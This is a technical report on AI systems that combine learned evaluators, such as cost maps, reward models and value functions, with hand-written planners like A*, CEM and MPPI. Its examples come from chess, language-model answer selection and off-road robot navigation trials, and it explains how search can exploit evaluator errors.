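# AI systems that pair a learned evaluator with a hand-built planner

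## The learned evaluator, the fixed optimizer and how they connect

Some AI systems decide what to do by searching. A hand-written program lists options, a model trained on data scores them, and the program picks one that scored well. Chess engines choose moves this way, and robots choose routes over rough ground using a cost map, a grid that rates how hard each patch of ground is to cross. Language-model systems do the same when they use best-of-n, which means drawing n answers to a question and keeping the one that a second model rates highest. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has proposed a similar design for machines far more capable than any of these.

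The learned scorer is the *evaluator*. The hand-written search is the *optimizer*, or *planner* when the options are courses of action. The split is appealing because engineers know how to write a good search and can read the code afterwards. They usually can't write down what makes a patch of ground safe or an answer helpful, so they leave that to learning. However, a search for high scores will also find the options that the evaluator wrongly scores high.

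The usual alternative is an *end-to-end policy*, a network that maps observations directly to actions. A driving policy, for example, takes in the view of the road and outputs a steering command without comparing options. An evaluator may still have shaped the policy during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes a standard method for chat models, in which engineers train a reward model on human comparisons of answers, then adjust the language model until its answers score well. The finished model answers without using the reward model. If the engineers instead keep the reward model and use it at run time to pick among sixteen draft answers, they have an evaluator with an optimizer on top.

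### Four steps, and where learning can enter

Nearly every system of this kind runs the same loop:

1. Propose some candidates: routes, action sequences, moves or answers.
2. Predict what each candidate would lead to. The part that does this is the *world model*.
3. Score the predicted results with the evaluator.
4. Choose, either by taking the best-scored candidate or by averaging the better ones.

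*SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) runs this loop in a simulated car ten times a second. Each time, the planner evaluates 135 candidate sequences of steering and speed commands, each covering 1.6 seconds. A learned world model predicts where each sequence would leave the car. The score adds the predicted reward along the way to the estimated value of the final situation, then subtracts a penalty for the predicted risk of a collision. The planner keeps the 16 best candidates, averages them with more weight on the higher scores, draws new candidates around that average, and repeats the scoring and averaging once. The car executes only the first action of the resulting plan, and the planner starts again from the new situation.

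A system that picks among finished answers to a question doesn't need the second step, prediction, because each answer is itself the result. In chess, a system can predict the position after each move exactly by applying the rules.

Any of the four steps can use learning. SAFER uses it in three. Its evaluator and world model are learned, and seven of its 135 candidate plans are either the plan of a network that imitates an expert driver or slight variations on it. In the simplest version of the planner in *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a trained generator supplies every candidate, and the hand-written part does little more than choose the one with the lowest predicted cost.

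Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, describe today's planners as usually hand-designed. The few common ones include the cross-entropy method (CEM) and model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which both sample many action sequences and shift towards the best-scored. Another is gradient descent, which adjusts a plan in small steps in the direction that improves its score. Sommer and Schilling instead trained a network to revise plans. It ran 9 plans per decision through the world model, while the strongest competing planner ran 9,000. Systems like theirs are outside the scope of this report, which covers learned evaluators paired with an optimizer that people wrote.

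### From hand-written to learned judgement

At first, people wrote both the evaluator and the planner by hand. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) proposed an evaluation that counted a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, with small corrections for weak pawns and mobility. He paired it with a minimax search, which assumes that each side will play its best move. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, still relied on roughly 8,000 features whose weights people had mostly set by hand. Later programs learned the evaluation but kept the same kind of search. In the late 1990s, Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver described in *TDLeaf(λ)* how their program KnightCap adjusted its evaluation weights from games it played online. Its rating rose from 1650 to about 2110 in 308 games. Stockfish added a neural network to its existing search in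 August 2020 (*Introducing NNUE Evaluation*) and gained more than 80 rating points. It removed the handcrafted evaluation in 2024, and its September 2026 release has a newer network and plays up to 44 points stronger than the previous version.

Shannon also saw why such a program has to search. In Nim, a game played with piles of matches, a simple formula determines exactly which positions are won, so a machine that has the formula plays perfectly by looking one move ahead. Chess has no such formula, so the program looks further ahead to reach positions that a crude evaluation can judge. Shannon warned that counting pieces is meaningless halfway through an exchange of queens, when White is a queen up until Black recaptures. A program that stopped its search there would rate the exchange as a huge win for White. Deeper search can therefore correct an evaluator's mistakes, which makes it less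 obvious that more search could ever do harm.

### What the score measures

Evaluators go by several names, and the names mark differences in what gets scored.

A *reward* scores one moment. In SAFER, it depends partly on how the car's speed compares with the speed it should be going given the hazards ahead. A *value* scores a situation by everything still to come. If two rooms are joined by a doorway and the goal is just behind the wall, the agent is close to it in distance but many steps away. Sommer and Schilling tested planners on such a task. With one of their two world models, MPPI reached nearby goals in 70.7% of trials when the score was plain distance in the world model's internal representation. With a learned value and the same planner and world model, it reached them in 95.3%, so the evaluator accounts for the gain.

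A *cost* is the same kind of number with the sign reversed, so lower is better. A planner might assign a cost of ten to a stretch of gravel and twenty to a bog. Planners often combine a score for each step with a score for wherever the plan stops. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, gives the representative objective as predicted rewards plus a value beyond the planning horizon. *Deep Value Model Predictive Control* (Farshidian, Hoeller and Hutter, 2019) uses costs and calls the two parts the running cost and the terminal cost. Its controller, which was tried on a robot that balances on a ball, gets both from a single learned value function.

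A *verifier* judges a finished candidate. For example, it might estimate the probability that each of sixteen worked answers to an arithmetic problem is right. The term has spread to robotics, where *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) uses it for a learned scorer that picks one of many sampled actions.

A *reward model* is an evaluator that learned from human labels or comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun give an example from a public dataset in which two language models were asked about the president of South Africa. One answered Jacob Zuma, and the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The human preferred the second answer. From many such pairs, the reward model learns to score answers so that the larger the gap between two scores, the more likely a human is to prefer the higher-scoring answer. Only the gaps affect its predictions, so adding a hundred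 to every answer's score would leave them unchanged.

The *true objective* is what the designers actually want, and every evaluator only approximates it. A planner normally can't compute it at run time, but researchers can often measure it afterwards by executing the plans in a simulator. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) did this for robot models that generate actions together with pictures of their consequences. It compared ordinary scores with an oracle that always takes the sampled action with the best real outcome, which shows the most that selection could achieve. The candidates included better actions, but the evaluators failed to pick them out, so the ordinary scores recovered little of the available improvement.

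### How hard the optimizer pushes

*Search strength* is how strongly the optimizer maximizes the score. It increases when the optimizer draws more candidates, looks further ahead or runs more rounds of improvement. MPPI also has a temperature, and lowering it makes the planner favour high scores more sharply. Bakshi and Bose call a temperature of 3 gentle and 0.01 hard. Near zero, MPPI puts all the weight on the top-scored plan and becomes best-of-n over plans.

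To compare searches that differ in all these settings, researchers measure how far the selection has moved away from the proposals. The usual measure is the *KL divergence*:

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here qᵢ is candidate i's weight before scoring and pᵢ is its weight afterwards. For a fixed list of 256 candidates that start with equal weights, the KL divergence is zero if the scores leave the weights unchanged, ln 16 (about 2.8 nats, the unit for natural logarithms) if the planner spreads its weight evenly over the best 16, and ln 256 (about 5.5 nats) if it puts all its weight on the top one. The divergence measures only how selective the planner was, so a high value is not a bad sign when the evaluator is right.

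*Exploitation* occurs when the optimizer chooses an option because the evaluator or the world model misjudges it, so the score rises without a matching gain in the true objective. This requires no intent and no information about the error, only that the optimizer select the option with the best score.

### Three routes

Suppose a delivery robot can reach its destination by gravel road, across a meadow or through a marsh. Its evaluator learned from drives on gravel and grass but none through a marsh, and this marsh looks like a flat lawn.

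| Route | True cost | Estimated cost | Underestimated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravel | 10 | 11 | −1 |
| Meadow | 12 | 13 | −1 |
| Marsh | 20 | 9 | 11 |

The planner picks the marsh, which has an estimate of 9 but a true value of 20. The search correctly found the lowest estimate. The evaluator is also fairly accurate on familiar ground. It is off by one on gravel and on grass, and it ranks those two correctly, so it would have passed a test on held-out drives over them. If the marsh had not been among the candidates, the robot would have taken the best route.

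The loss here is 10, the difference between the true costs of the marsh and the gravel. Qu and colleagues prove a limit on that loss which holds for any set of candidates. The planner took the marsh because its estimate was no higher than the gravel's, so the loss can't be more than the marsh's underestimate minus the gravel's, which is 11 − (−1) = 12. The error in the meadow's estimate doesn't affect this limit. If the evaluator estimates the best route correctly, errors on other routes cause no loss unless one of those routes ends up with the lowest estimate, in which case a single error can cause a very large loss. Overestimating the best route can also cause a loss. If the marsh were removed and the evaluator put the gravel at 15 and the meadow correctly at 12, the planner would take the meadow and lose 2. An error shared by all the routes does no harm, since adding five to every estimate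 in the table wouldn't change the planner's choice.

Noise in the evaluator's estimates is enough to make a planner too optimistic about the route it picks, though gaps in the training data make the problem worse. Suppose three routes each take 10 minutes, and each estimate is independently either 8 or 12 minutes, with equal probability. Each estimate is unbiased, but the planner picks the lowest, which is 8 unless all three are 12. That happens one time in eight, so the estimate for the chosen route averages 8.5 minutes. With ten routes, the average is almost exactly 8. Qu and colleagues prove the general version, known as the optimizer's curse: even if the estimates are unbiased for every candidate, the estimate for the one the planner picks will, on average, be too optimistic or at best correct.

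The same gap appears in real planners. Liu and colleagues tested a gradient-descent planner in 720 situations in a simulated maze. They executed its plans after different amounts of search and measured the true error, which is how far from the current subgoal the plans ended. The first 10 steps of optimization cut the true error from 25.3 to 23.0. It was 22.8 after 30 steps but had risen to 23.4 after 90. The predicted error kept falling throughout, and the gap between predicted and true error nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7. The world model was at fault, because the score was just the distance between the predicted endpoint and the subgoal.

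Liu and colleagues tested whether that world model could pick the best of eight action sequences. With recorded sequences from the training data, it picked the best one 27% of the time, against 12.5% for a random guess. With plans that long searches had produced, it did so 12% of the time, about the same as guessing.

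## Learning a cost map and planning a robot's route over it

A robot that crosses open country usually starts by turning its sensor readings into a grid seen from above. Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, shows the shape of the ground, and cameras or satellite images show its colour and texture. Each square cell has a short list of numbers, such as its slope and the height of the tallest thing in it. The evaluator turns that list into a single number, the penalty for crossing the cell, and a search finds the route with the lowest total penalty.

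Early outdoor robots classified ground only as passable or impassable. *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2010) explains why that fails in rough country. Slopes, ditches, bushes and small rocks are all passable to some degree, so a robot with just two categories drives either too aggressively or too timidly.

Engineers can also set graded penalties by hand. *SuperNav-1.5* (2026) describes such a map for a four-legged robot, with cells five centimetres wide. Occupied cells are off limits, and free cells carry no penalty unless they are close to an obstacle. Unknown cells are also off limits unless the operator allows the robot to cross them at a fixed penalty of 80. Rules like these work for avoiding obstacles, but they don't help a robot choose between crossing tall grass and taking a longer route on gravel.

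The usual search is A* ("A star"). It keeps a list of the cells it has reached and the cost of getting to each, and continues from the cell where the cost so far plus the estimated remaining cost is lowest. If that estimate is never too high, A* returns the lowest-cost route on the grid. *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (Jia, Li and How, 2025) ensures this by multiplying the straight-line distance to the goal by the lowest cell cost on the map. In that paper, the cost of a step is the average cost of the two cells times the distance between their centres, so a diagonal step costs about 1.4 times as much as a straight one between cells of equal cost.

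### How prices decide the route

Suppose the direct route to the goal crosses five cells of tall grass, each with cost c, and a detour crosses nine cells of short grass, each with cost 1. The direct route costs 5c and the detour costs 9, so the planner chooses the direct route when c is below 1.8. If the true value of c is 1.5 and the evaluator estimates 1.7, the error doesn't change the route. If the evaluator estimates 1.9, the planner chooses the detour, which modestly raises the true cost from 7.5 to 9.

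Multiplying every cell's cost by ten would not change the chosen route, but adding a constant to every cell can, because the routes differ in length. With 2 added to each cell, the detour costs 27 and the direct route 5(c + 2), so the planner would cross tall grass with an original cost of up to 3.4. A map that overestimates the cost of all ground by the same amount therefore makes the planner more likely to choose short routes through bad terrain.

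A third route might be only four cells long, with three cells of short grass and one of ditch. The ditch would trap the robot, so its true cost is 100 and the route's is 103. If the evaluator mistakes the ditch for ordinary vegetation and assigns it a cost of 2, the route appears to cost 5. The tall-grass route costs 7.5 with tall grass at 1.5, and the detour costs 9, so the planner drives the robot into the ditch. Any assigned cost below 4.5 for the ditch would have the same effect.

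One wrong cell can be enough to send the robot into the ditch. If the ditch runs across forty cells and the evaluator assigns the right cost to thirty-nine but too low a cost to the fortieth, the search will route the robot through the fortieth whenever the total cost of that path is low enough. The map's average accuracy over the ditch cells would still be 97.5%.

### Learning prices from an expert's routes

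People who drive well off-road are poor at putting their preferences into words, as Silver and colleagues note, let alone into prices. They can show a good route, though. *Maximum-margin planning* turns each demonstrated route into a condition on the prices: the expert's route must be cheaper than every other route between the same two points, and cheaper by a wide margin than routes that differ a lot from it. Nobody could check every route, but it is enough to check the cheapest one, and finding the cheapest route is the planner's job. Training therefore runs the planner over and over:

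1. Price every cell as a weighted sum of its features.
2. Plan from the expert's start to the expert's goal, with a small discount on cells away from the expert's route. The discount creates the margin.
3. Add up the features along both routes.
4. Raise the weight of any feature that is more common on the planner's route, and lower the weight of any that is more common on the expert's.

In symbols, the update is

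w ← w + η(F_planner − F_expert − λw)

where w holds the weights, each F is a total of features along a route, η sets the step size and λ keeps the weights small.

In the earlier example of two grass routes, tall grass starts with a cost of 1.2 per cell and short grass with a cost of 1, and the expert drove around the tall grass. The planner goes straight through five cells of tall grass because that route totals 6, while the expert's detour over nine cells of short grass totals 9. Leaving out the margin and the λ term, one update with a step size of 0.02 raises the cost of tall grass to 1.3 and lowers that of short grass to 0.82. The planner still goes straight, since that route totals 6.5 and the detour 7.38. A second update changes the costs to 1.4 and 0.64, and the planner now takes the detour, which totals 5.76 compared with 7 for the straight route.

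A weighted sum can't express every preference. For example, height may be dangerous in a boulder but not in a clump of reeds. *Learning to search* (Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, 2009) extended the method to non-linear costs under the name LEARCH. LEARCH marks the cost of a cell as too low if only the planner's route visits it and too high if only the expert's route does. Marks on cells that both routes visit cancel out. It then fits a simple model R to the marks and multiplies every cell's cost by e^(ηR). R extends the correction to similar ground elsewhere, and the multiplication keeps costs positive.

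LEARCH raises costs only where the planner would have gone and the expert didn't, so it doesn't penalize all the ground beside the expert's track. It also doesn't assume that everything the expert drove over is good ground, since an expert may cross a rough patch to avoid something worse.

The main difficulty in learning a cost map from expert drives is that people don't drive optimal routes. If an expert swings wide across a uniform field, the longer route has a higher total cost than the direct one for any positive cost of grass. Training therefore keeps pushing the cost of grass towards zero, which spoils what the map has learned from other drives. Silver and colleagues dealt with this by giving cost increases and decreases equal total weight. They also let the planner straighten each demonstration within a narrow corridor before comparing it with the planner's own route.

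### The Crusher trials

Most of the early field evidence comes from Crusher, an off-road vehicle that Silver and colleagues used at Carnegie Mellon University. In *High Performance Outdoor Navigation from Overhead Data using Imitation Learning* (2008), Silver, Bagnell and Stentz learned cost maps from satellite and aerial data and tested them over more than 300 km of autonomous driving.

The 2010 paper compares learned maps with hand-made ones. At each of two sites, Crusher drove the same course once with each kind of overhead map. Its routes were slightly longer with the learned map, at 6.63 km against 6.49 km at the first site and 6.01 km against 5.81 km at the second. The team scored the ground it crossed with the vehicle's onboard cost function, which engineers had written by hand. By that measure, the learned map's routes had a 23% lower cost at the first site and a 15% lower cost at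 the second. The highest cost at any point was also lower, at 24 against 265 at the first site and 100 against 518 at the second. On a separate two-square-kilometre site, drawing example routes to learn from took 12 minutes, while labelling terrain and tuning costs by hand took an hour and produced a map that matched expert routes less well.

The team then trained a cost function for data from the onboard sensors, where the hand-written version was a stronger baseline. Engineers had made 145 changes to its structure and more than 300 to its parameters over more than three years. The learned version needed about 3 km of demonstration driving. In more than 150 km of comparison trials, the result depended on which planner the team had used in training. Crusher had a global planner that ignored the vehicle's turning limits and a local planner that chose among a few feasible manoeuvres.

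Costs that the team learned with the global planner doubled the rate of safety stops, from 0.027 per leg of the course with hand-written costs to 0.054. The global planner assumes the vehicle can turn anywhere, so a slightly higher cost is enough to make it go round an obstacle. A real vehicle has to swerve widely, which is worthwhile only if the obstacle's cost is much higher. When the team trained with the local planner and first converted each demonstration into manoeuvres it could perform, the rate was 0.030, statistically indistinguishable from the rate with hand-written costs. Crusher also drove slightly faster, at 3.39 m/s against 3.24.

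LEARCH can work with almost any planner that returns a low-cost route, but it fits the costs to the planner used in training. An engineer who later swaps the planner may have to learn the costs again, even though the ground hasn't changed.

### When drivers disagree

If some drivers go through the tall grass and others go round it, no set of prices makes both routes strictly the cheapest. *Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning* replaces the strict ranking with probabilities. (Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring costs or rewards from behaviour.) It assumes that drivers usually take cheap routes but sometimes take dearer ones:

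P(route) ∝ e^(−cost of route)

Training then looks for the prices that make the recorded drives most probable. If r is a cell's reward, or minus its price, the gradient for that cell is

∂L/∂r = μ_D − E[μ]

where μ_D is how often the drivers visited the cell and E[μ] is how often the model expects them to. If the model expects too many visits, the price goes up. If it expects too few, the price goes down.

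With tall grass at 1.2, the two routes cost 6 and 9, so the model predicts that drivers will choose the tall grass over the detour by e³ to 1, or about 20 to 1. Suppose only three in ten drivers went through the tall grass. Training raises the cost of tall grass until the model also predicts 30%, which happens when the detour's total cost is lower by ln(7/3), about 0.85. If short grass stays at 1, tall grass settles at about 1.97.

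*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) used this gradient to train a neural network. In each round, the network assigns a cost to every cell in the grid, and value iteration finds the best way onward from each one. The algorithm then calculates how often each cell should be visited, subtracts this from the actual number of visits, and passes the difference back through the network. In *Watch This*, Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner (2016) scaled this up to more than 25,000 short trajectories from over 120 km of driving by thirteen people, who took a modified golf cart along the footpaths and cycle lanes of Milton Keynes. The learned costs matched human driving better than the hand-designed cost function used on the team's own research vehicles. They also kept working when the sensors were misaligned, while the hand-designed function failed badly.

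This method takes a lot of computation because it solves the planning problem for the whole grid at every update. The Milton Keynes grid was only 25 metres across, and the drivers' movements had to fit a small set of steps between cells. *TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) avoids the full calculation by comparing the expert's route with one from the sampling planner MPPI. It can also take the vehicle's steering into account during training.

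*Trailblazer* (Viswanath, Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) puts A* inside the network's training. Ordinary A* gives no gradient, because a tiny change to one value in the cost map usually leaves the route as it was and occasionally changes it completely. Trailblazer uses a variant called Neural A*, which still makes definite choices but can pass the error back through every step of the search. The loss compares the cells the search opened with the cells on the driven route, so training also discourages unnecessary search.

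The team trained Trailblazer on 4,000 examples from a simulator and then on GPS tracks that drivers had uploaded to OpenStreetMap. Trailblazer served as the long-range planner in field tests in North Carolina. The paper calls the performance robust but gives no distances, success rates or comparisons, so the tests show little more than that the system ran on a real vehicle. The training works only with a search that can pass errors back, which rules out standard A* and most planners that model how a vehicle moves.

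### Learning prices without a planner

A robot can also label the ground by driving on it. Jia and colleagues measured how strongly their vehicle shook up and down over a tenth of a second. They divided the result by the vehicle's speed, because the same bump shakes a faster vehicle harder, and attached it to the cell the vehicle was crossing. A network then learned to predict this value from camera and lidar data. Slip gives a similar label. WayFASTER, which they compared with their own system, divides the robot's actual speed by its commanded speed. *Value Function-Guided MPPI for Hierarchical Planning and Control in Off-Road Autonomous Navigation* (2026) describes another system, which learns from a few minutes of driving and treats ground as harder to cross where the robot does not keep to its commanded speed.

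These methods need no expert route and no planner during training, so any planner can use the map. But someone has to decide how much farther the robot should drive to avoid a given amount of shaking. The robot also can't learn from experience that something is an obstacle without driving into it.

A driven track can teach more than a single bump, but it is tempting to read too much into the ground beside it. Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation*, treat unvisited ground as unknown. Their network looks at satellite images, aerial lidar and OpenStreetMap data, and learns to predict which cells lie in a driven corridor. The basic form of the loss is

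πR_P⁺ + (R_U⁻ − πR_P⁻)

The first term penalizes low scores on driven ground. R_U⁻ penalizes high scores on unvisited ground, but some of that ground is good and just has no track on it. The loss therefore subtracts πR_P⁻, an estimate of how much of the penalty falls on such ground, where π is the share of all cells that belong in a corridor. This *positive-unlabelled* approach needs no planner in training and no model of who was driving, so it suits anonymous GPS tracks. The finished map works with ordinary A*.

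Tracks alone weren't enough, however. The network has a second output for the terrain itself, and the planner uses only that one, setting each cell's value in the cost map to 1 minus its predicted traversability. Roads, past tracks, and lidar measurements of slope, sudden height changes and surface reflection all help train this output. On 73 pairs of routes, the full version scored heavily used corridors 0.200 higher than rarely used alternatives, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the corridor loss alone, the gap was 0.019. As the paper describes it, that loss doesn't train the terrain output directly, which makes the small gap less surprising. But the gap was also only 0.094 for a version with a single output that received all the training signals at once.

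### The Warthog trials

Viswanath and colleagues collected 299 scenes covering about 1,244 square kilometres, with 1,130 km of driven tracks. They held back 20 scenes to test how closely A* routes over each map followed 356 real drives, which averaged 412 metres in length. For each map they generated four routes and kept the one nearest to the real drive. They measured closeness by the Fréchet distance, which is the shortest leash that would let a person walk one route and a dog the other without either turning back. The average distance was 61.3 metres for the new map, 68.4 for a hand-designed map with weights tuned for each site, and 91.6 for Trailblazer's maps. Even the best map's routes strayed far from the human's, though several routes are often equally good in open country.

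The team then drove a Clearpath Warthog, an off-road robot, at up to 2 m/s over seven routes at two sites in Texas that were not in the training data. The learned map supplied a long-range route, and a local planner followed it while avoiding obstacles that the onboard sensors detected. The robot also drove four of the routes using the local planner without the map. The baseline was a person steering the robot by remote control.

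| Route | Human's distance | Extra distance with map | Extra distance, local planner alone | Interventions with map | Interventions, local planner alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 m | 4.7% | 12.5% | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 379 m | 1.8% | 3.4% | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 765 m | 5.9% | 17.8% | 1 | 8 |
| 4 | 195 m | 12.8% | 21.0% | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 393 m | 8.1% | not run | 2 | not run |
| 6 | 1,680 m | 2.0% | not run | 3 | not run |
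| 7 | 1,680 m | 16.4% | not run | 1 | not run |

On the four shared routes, the robot with the map drove 5.5% farther than the human, compared with 13.9% for the local planner alone. The operator stepped in twice with the map and 14 times without it. On Route 1, the robot with the map went around a levee. The local planner alone couldn't sense the flat ground beyond the levee, so it climbed the embankment and came dangerously close to the water.

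Those headline figures leave out the three routes that the team considered too dangerous for the local planner alone. Across all seven routes, the extra distance averaged 7.4% per route. The 5.5% was calculated from total distances, and the same calculation for all seven gives 8.0%. Part of the increase comes from Route 7, which was a deliberate second-best alternative to Route 6. The operator intervened eight times in 5.8 km, or about once every 730 metres. The sample is small, and more than half of the local planner's interventions came from Route 3.

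The trials compare a robot that has a map of the distant terrain with one that doesn't. They strongly support long-range planning from overhead data, but they can't show how much of the gain came from learning the cost map, because no robot drove with the hand-designed one. In offline tests, routes planned with the hand-designed map were on average only about 12% farther from the human routes than those planned with the learned map.

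The learned map's errors mostly made the robot too cautious. The map assigned too high a cost to the edges between grass and brush and to the margins of drainage channels. On Route 4 it sent the robot around light woodland that a human would have driven through. Some of the extra distance came from the local planner, which drifted from the planned line and swerved around nearby hazards. The handover between the two planners was also sensitive to timing and to how far ahead the robot looked.

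### How wrong prices show up in the field

Setting a cost too low is more dangerous than setting it too high, and the direction of the goal can make the error worse. Triest and colleagues tested four versions of their system on a full-size all-terrain vehicle over a snowy 1.4 km course. The simplest version assigned a low cost to vegetation outside the camera's view. The next waypoint was directly behind that vegetation, so the vehicle drove in and got stuck in a dead end. Versions that had also learned to fill in unseen parts of the map assigned the same area a higher cost and took a longer route on the trail.

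Unfamiliar objects cause a similar failure. The training drives had contained no traffic cones, and two of the versions assigned too low a cost to a group of them on the trail. The best version predicted a range of costs for each cell and planned with a value weighted towards the high end, so uncertain ground got a higher cost. It steered round the cones and finished with no collisions and one intervention. The same network without this weighting had two collisions. The weighting made the vehicle slightly slower, averaging 4.49 m/s instead of 4.79 m/s.

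Demonstrations rarely contain the worst hazards, because competent drivers avoid them. Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner (2016), in *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning*, point out that ground which neither the driver nor the planner visits in training produces no error signal. The network can only infer the cost of that ground from ground that looks similar. When the planner does cut through a hazard in training, the hazard's cost is raised because the expert's route avoided it, so a planner that tries bad routes in training is useful. To set costs for unvisited ground, Wulfmeier and colleagues first trained the network to copy a hand-made cost map, then refined it on human driving. This improved its predictions of human routes and its handling of rare features such as stairs and slopes.

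Learning from slip has the same limitation. In Jia and colleagues' simulated forest, WayFASTER drove at a tree as though it were passable, because its training data contained no collisions with trees. In their field tests, it completed one of 15 short drives. A system that judged terrain by shape alone completed four, and often failed because it mistook tall grass for an obstacle. Their own system completed 13. It used shape to find a route around trees and rocks, and used predictions of shaking to adjust the path and speed.

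If a map gives a meadow too high a cost, the robot goes around it and never collects the data that would correct the error, whereas if the cost of a ditch is too low, the planner sends the robot there and it discovers the error by driving in. An operator can sometimes correct the costs before the robot drives. *Terrain Costmap Generation via Scaled Preference Conditioning* (2025) describes a method in which the operator clicks on two patches of ground and states how strongly to prefer one over the other. A fixed rule that blocks occupied cells also helps, because it applies whatever the learned costs are.

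Even a correct cost can become outdated. *Trailblazer* gives the example of a dry riverbed that looks like a good route from above but is impassable when the robot arrives. A heap of sand that wasn't on the map blocked the Warthog's sixth route. The local planner stopped the robot, the system assigned a high cost to that spot, and a new search found a way around it.

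## Planning actions with model-predictive control and a learned evaluator

To follow a route over a cost map, a vehicle needs steering and throttle commands several times a second, and the right commands depend on its speed and how sharply it can turn. Model-predictive control (MPC) finds these commands by searching for the best sequence of actions over a short *horizon*, the next H steps. The vehicle executes the first action, observes where it has ended up, and plans again from there. This is also called receding-horizon planning because the horizon moves forward with the vehicle.

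Planning again at every step corrects small errors. If a wheel slips, the next plan starts from the vehicle's actual position. But each plan has to be ready before the next action is due, so plans usually cover only a short period, called the horizon. In SAFER, the simulated car's plans cover 1.6 seconds. A plan that scores well over that time may still lead into a dead end, so the planner also needs an estimate of how well the car will do after the horizon.

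In *Plan Online, Learn Offline*, Lowrey, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2018) have the planner maximize

r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + … + γ^(H−1) r(s_(H−1), a_(H−1)) + γ^H V̂(s_H)

Each s is a predicted situation, each a is an action, and r is the reward for one step. The *discount factor* γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count less. V̂ is the *terminal value*, a learned estimate of the total reward after the plan ends.

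### Searching by sampling

The cross-entropy method (CEM) searches in rounds:

1. Start with a mean and a spread for each action in the plan, such as steering straight ahead, give or take 10 degrees.
2. Draw a few hundred action sequences at random around that mean.
3. Predict where each sequence leads, and score it.
4. Keep the best few, perhaps one in ten.
5. Replace the old mean and spread with those of the sequences just kept.
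6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 several times, then execute the first action of the mean plan.

If the best three plans steer by 6, 8 and 10 degrees, the new mean is 8 degrees and the spread falls from 10 degrees to about 1.6. The next round searches that narrow range closely, so it will probably miss a better plan that steers 15 degrees the other way.

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) doesn't discard the weaker plans. It gives them less weight:

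1. Take the plan from the previous step and move it forward by one action.
2. Make many copies and add random noise to each.
3. Predict where each copy leads, and score it.
4. Give each copy a weight proportional to e^(score/λ), where λ is the temperature.
5. Average the copies using those weights, and execute the first action.

Suppose three plans score 1, 2 and 3. At a temperature of 1, their weights are about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. If the plans begin by steering −10, 0 and 10 degrees, the robot steers by their weighted average, about 5.8 degrees. At a temperature of 0.1, the third plan gets 99.995% of the weight and the robot steers by almost exactly 10 degrees. The KL divergence from equal weights rises from 0.27 nats to 1.10, the maximum for three plans.

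Averaging can fail when two good plans differ greatly. If one passes a tree on the left and the other passes it on the right, their average leads straight into the tree. A lower temperature makes this less likely, but it also makes the robot rely more on a single score.

The exponential weights come from a result in control theory that Farshidian and colleagues summarize. If random disturbances act through the same channels as the controls, and are larger where control is penalized less, the best distribution over paths is the original one multiplied by e^(−cost/λ). MPPI estimates that distribution by sampling. For systems that don't meet these conditions, the weights are only a sensible heuristic.

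### What learning can supply

Several parts of an MPC planner can be learned. A learned cost map can supply the running cost of each step, with the planner looking up the cost of the ground under each predicted position. The terminal value can also be learned, as can the world model, which usually is when the robot plans from camera images.

The last is a learned measure of distance to a goal image. A network called an encoder turns the image into a list of numbers, its *features*, and the planner chooses actions whose predicted outcomes have features close to the goal's, so nobody has to write a reward. However, a state with features similar to the goal's can still be many actions away from it, as in Sommer and Schilling's two-room task.

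Lowrey and colleagues showed what a terminal value adds by using MPPI, with an accurate simulator as the world model, to get a simulated humanoid off the floor. With a short horizon and no terminal value, the humanoid quickly sat up, but the planner couldn't find the longer chain of actions needed to stand. Adding a learned terminal value let it stand up consistently, even when the researchers removed every intermediate reward and scored each plan only by the value of the situation 64 steps ahead.

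A terminal value doesn't account for what happens before the plan ends, though. In 2019, Farshidian and colleagues tested their Deep Value MPC on a simulated robot that balances on a ball. The robot had three seconds to reach a target, usually with a wall in the way. Hitting a wall ended the attempt with a penalty, but the planner's equations of motion didn't include the walls. When the learned value scored only the end of the plan, the robot often hit them. Long horizons made the planner more likely to plan a path through a wall, because the path could end somewhere good on the other side. The robot learned to avoid the walls when the value function also supplied the running cost.

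### How much a wrong terminal value can cost

Suppose the world model is exact and the terminal value is never wrong by more than e. A planner that looks one step ahead may overrate the action it picks by γe and underrate the best action by γe, so one decision can lose up to 2γe. The same loss can recur at every later step, so the total discounted loss is at most 2γe / (1 − γ). Lowrey and colleagues note that some problems reach this limit exactly.

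The limit for longer horizons follows from a result that Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018) use in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning*. A planner that looks H steps ahead picks the same first action as a one-step planner with a better value function, namely the one obtained by searching H − 1 steps from each next situation. Every step of search shrinks the largest possible error by a factor of γ. Replacing e with γ^(H−1) e gives

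loss ≤ 2γ^H e / (1 − γ)

| Horizon H | Largest possible loss when γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 198e |
| 20 | 163.6e |
| 200 | 26.8e |

Looking 20 steps ahead instead of one lowers the limit by only 17%. The horizon must be hundreds of steps long before the terminal value becomes nearly irrelevant.

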